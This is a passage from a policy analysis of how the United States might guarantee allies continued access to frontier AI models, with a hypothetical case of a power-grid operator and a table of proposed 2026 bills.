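| Joint decisions | Allies help with the design | No | No | Shared standards, possibly developed together |
| Shared security duties | Yes, including incident reports and limits on transfer | Security evaluations and audits | Duties on developers and agencies | Common risk assessments |
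| Separate rules for hosted use and weights | Yes | Local deployment where suitable | No | No |

Publishing criteria would give American officials less freedom and embarrass countries that fell short, as placement in the middle tier did in 2025. It would place almost no burden on developers. RUSI acknowledges that standards bodies work slowly and suggests publishing minimum rules first, such as what triggers a review, with formal standards to follow.

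Giving notice before ending access leaves time for an attack, and some of the people at risk are American, so a notice period should come with an emergency exception. If revocation were limited to emergencies, the president could no longer threaten to switch off a model to gain leverage in a tariff dispute. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would create a related domestic power, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. A full shutdown would affect Americans as well as foreigners, so officials would have more reason to use it sparingly.

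Joint decisions would slow Washington down. Allies would also have to enforce those decisions at home, including unpopular ones, as CoCom's members did. A narrower arrangement would give allies a right to be consulted but no veto.

Security duties fall mainly on foreign users, who would also have to control access to the models under Chicago Policy Review's plan. A large bank can manage that, but a small water company may decide that the model isn't worth the extra work. Security duties would do more than the other features for American influence over AI rules, because foreign organisations would be following agreed deployment standards every day.

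Washington could guarantee allies hosted access to a model much more easily than it could give them the weights, because it could still cut off hosted access in a real emergency. An ally that received the weights would need guards, secure buildings and trusted staff to prevent theft. But only the weights would protect the ally if Washington cut off access. The two sides might compromise by sharing the weights of an older model that free models already match. This would add little danger and give the ally a fallback that doesn't depend on a Chinese developer.

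### Can a president bind the next one?

No American promise of access could be completely binding, but some forms would be stronger than others. The next president can cancel an executive order on the first day. A statute lasts until Congress changes it, but security laws usually leave the president broad exceptions. Even a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, isn't completely binding, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate again, as George W. Bush did with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

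A government can still make its promises harder to break. Congress could require a written finding of emergency, sent to its committees, each time access is withdrawn, and could let a suspension expire after two weeks unless officials renewed it. Contracts could require the provider to compensate customers or help them move to another model. Companies can also promise to resist, as Microsoft has done, according to RUSI, by pledging to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit would help only if a judge blocked the order before it took effect, and Anthropic had only 90 minutes before the order it received took effect.

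Mutual dependence may be an ally's best protection against losing access. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, Taiwan has the most advanced chip factories, and the Gulf states have money and energy. An article in Chicago Policy Review predicts that they will use these in bargaining, but warns that the more Washington depends on a foreign supplier, the harder it will try to find a replacement. Countries such as Portugal and Kenya have nothing comparable, so they gain most from rules that treat every partner alike.

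### A power-grid operator under two regimes

Suppose a grid operator in a mid-sized allied country has 1,000 programs to check for flaws. Using a restricted American model, it can check 50 a week and finish in 20 weeks. In week 8, with 400 done, Washington decides to withdraw the model. The operator's fallback is an open-weight model that takes four weeks to install and checks 25 programs a week. In week 26, attackers get a model as good as the one the operator lost. These numbers are invented, though the six months attackers take to get such a model is within the measured lag in cybersecurity.

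| What happens in week 8 | Programs unchecked in week 26 | Operator finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary regime: access ends at once | 250 | Week 36 |
| Guaranteed regime: policy change with four weeks' notice | 50 | Week 28 |
| Guaranteed regime: two-week emergency suspension, then access returns | 0 | Week 22 |

Under the discretionary regime, the operator checks nothing for four weeks while it installs the fallback. It doesn't know why it lost the model or whether to wait, and its government isn't sure which American office to call. If it gets notice, it checks another 200 programs with the better model while engineers install the fallback. It can also check the most dangerous systems first, such as those that open and close circuit breakers.

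In a genuine emergency, the operator also loses access at once under the guaranteed regime, but it receives a reason and a review date, so it can decide whether two idle weeks are worse than a costly switch. In return, it must meet the common security standard, log who uses the model and report incidents from the start.

The operator could also have installed the fallback before week 8 without anyone's permission. Under the discretionary regime, that alone would leave 150 programs unchecked in week 26 instead of 250. The example makes both regimes look better by counting programs checked rather than programs repaired, since a grid operator may have to wait for a planned outage to install a fix.

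### Agreements and bills in late 2026

No published agreement guarantees an ally continued access to American frontier models. The Sydney commitment comes closest, but the ministers set no conditions for withdrawing a model and provided no remedy for a country that lost access. They discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, which could be the start of shared criteria. The G7's trusted-partners plan would have been more useful. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that it would have let member countries use advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences.

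Proposed bills in the Senate (Reuters, May) and House (Legisletter, *H.R. 6996*) would help allies buy American AI. The BLADE Act would punish those who copy it (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026), and a draft Senate bill would control dangerous models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | Meaning for allies |
|---|---|---|
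| Shaheen–Ricketts bill, May 2026 | Create a State Department office and a $500 million fund to subsidise allied purchases of US technology | Cheaper and faster buying |
| Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act | Organise exports of the full US AI stack, with standards for privacy and security | A clearer route to American suppliers |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, April 2026 | List companies that copy US models and allow sanctions | A strategy for working with allies on detection |
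| BLADE Act, August 2026 | List foreign distillers, then impose export controls and financial sanctions | Risk for allied companies that act as middlemen |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | A legal basis for blocking that could also include allied safeguards |

The two purchasing bills would increase allies' reliance on American models, but neither, as reported, would commit the United States to keeping those models available. Such a commitment would fit more naturally in the Senate draft, because a law that lets officials block a model has to define when they may do so. The same clause could require notice to allies or exempt their power grids. Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
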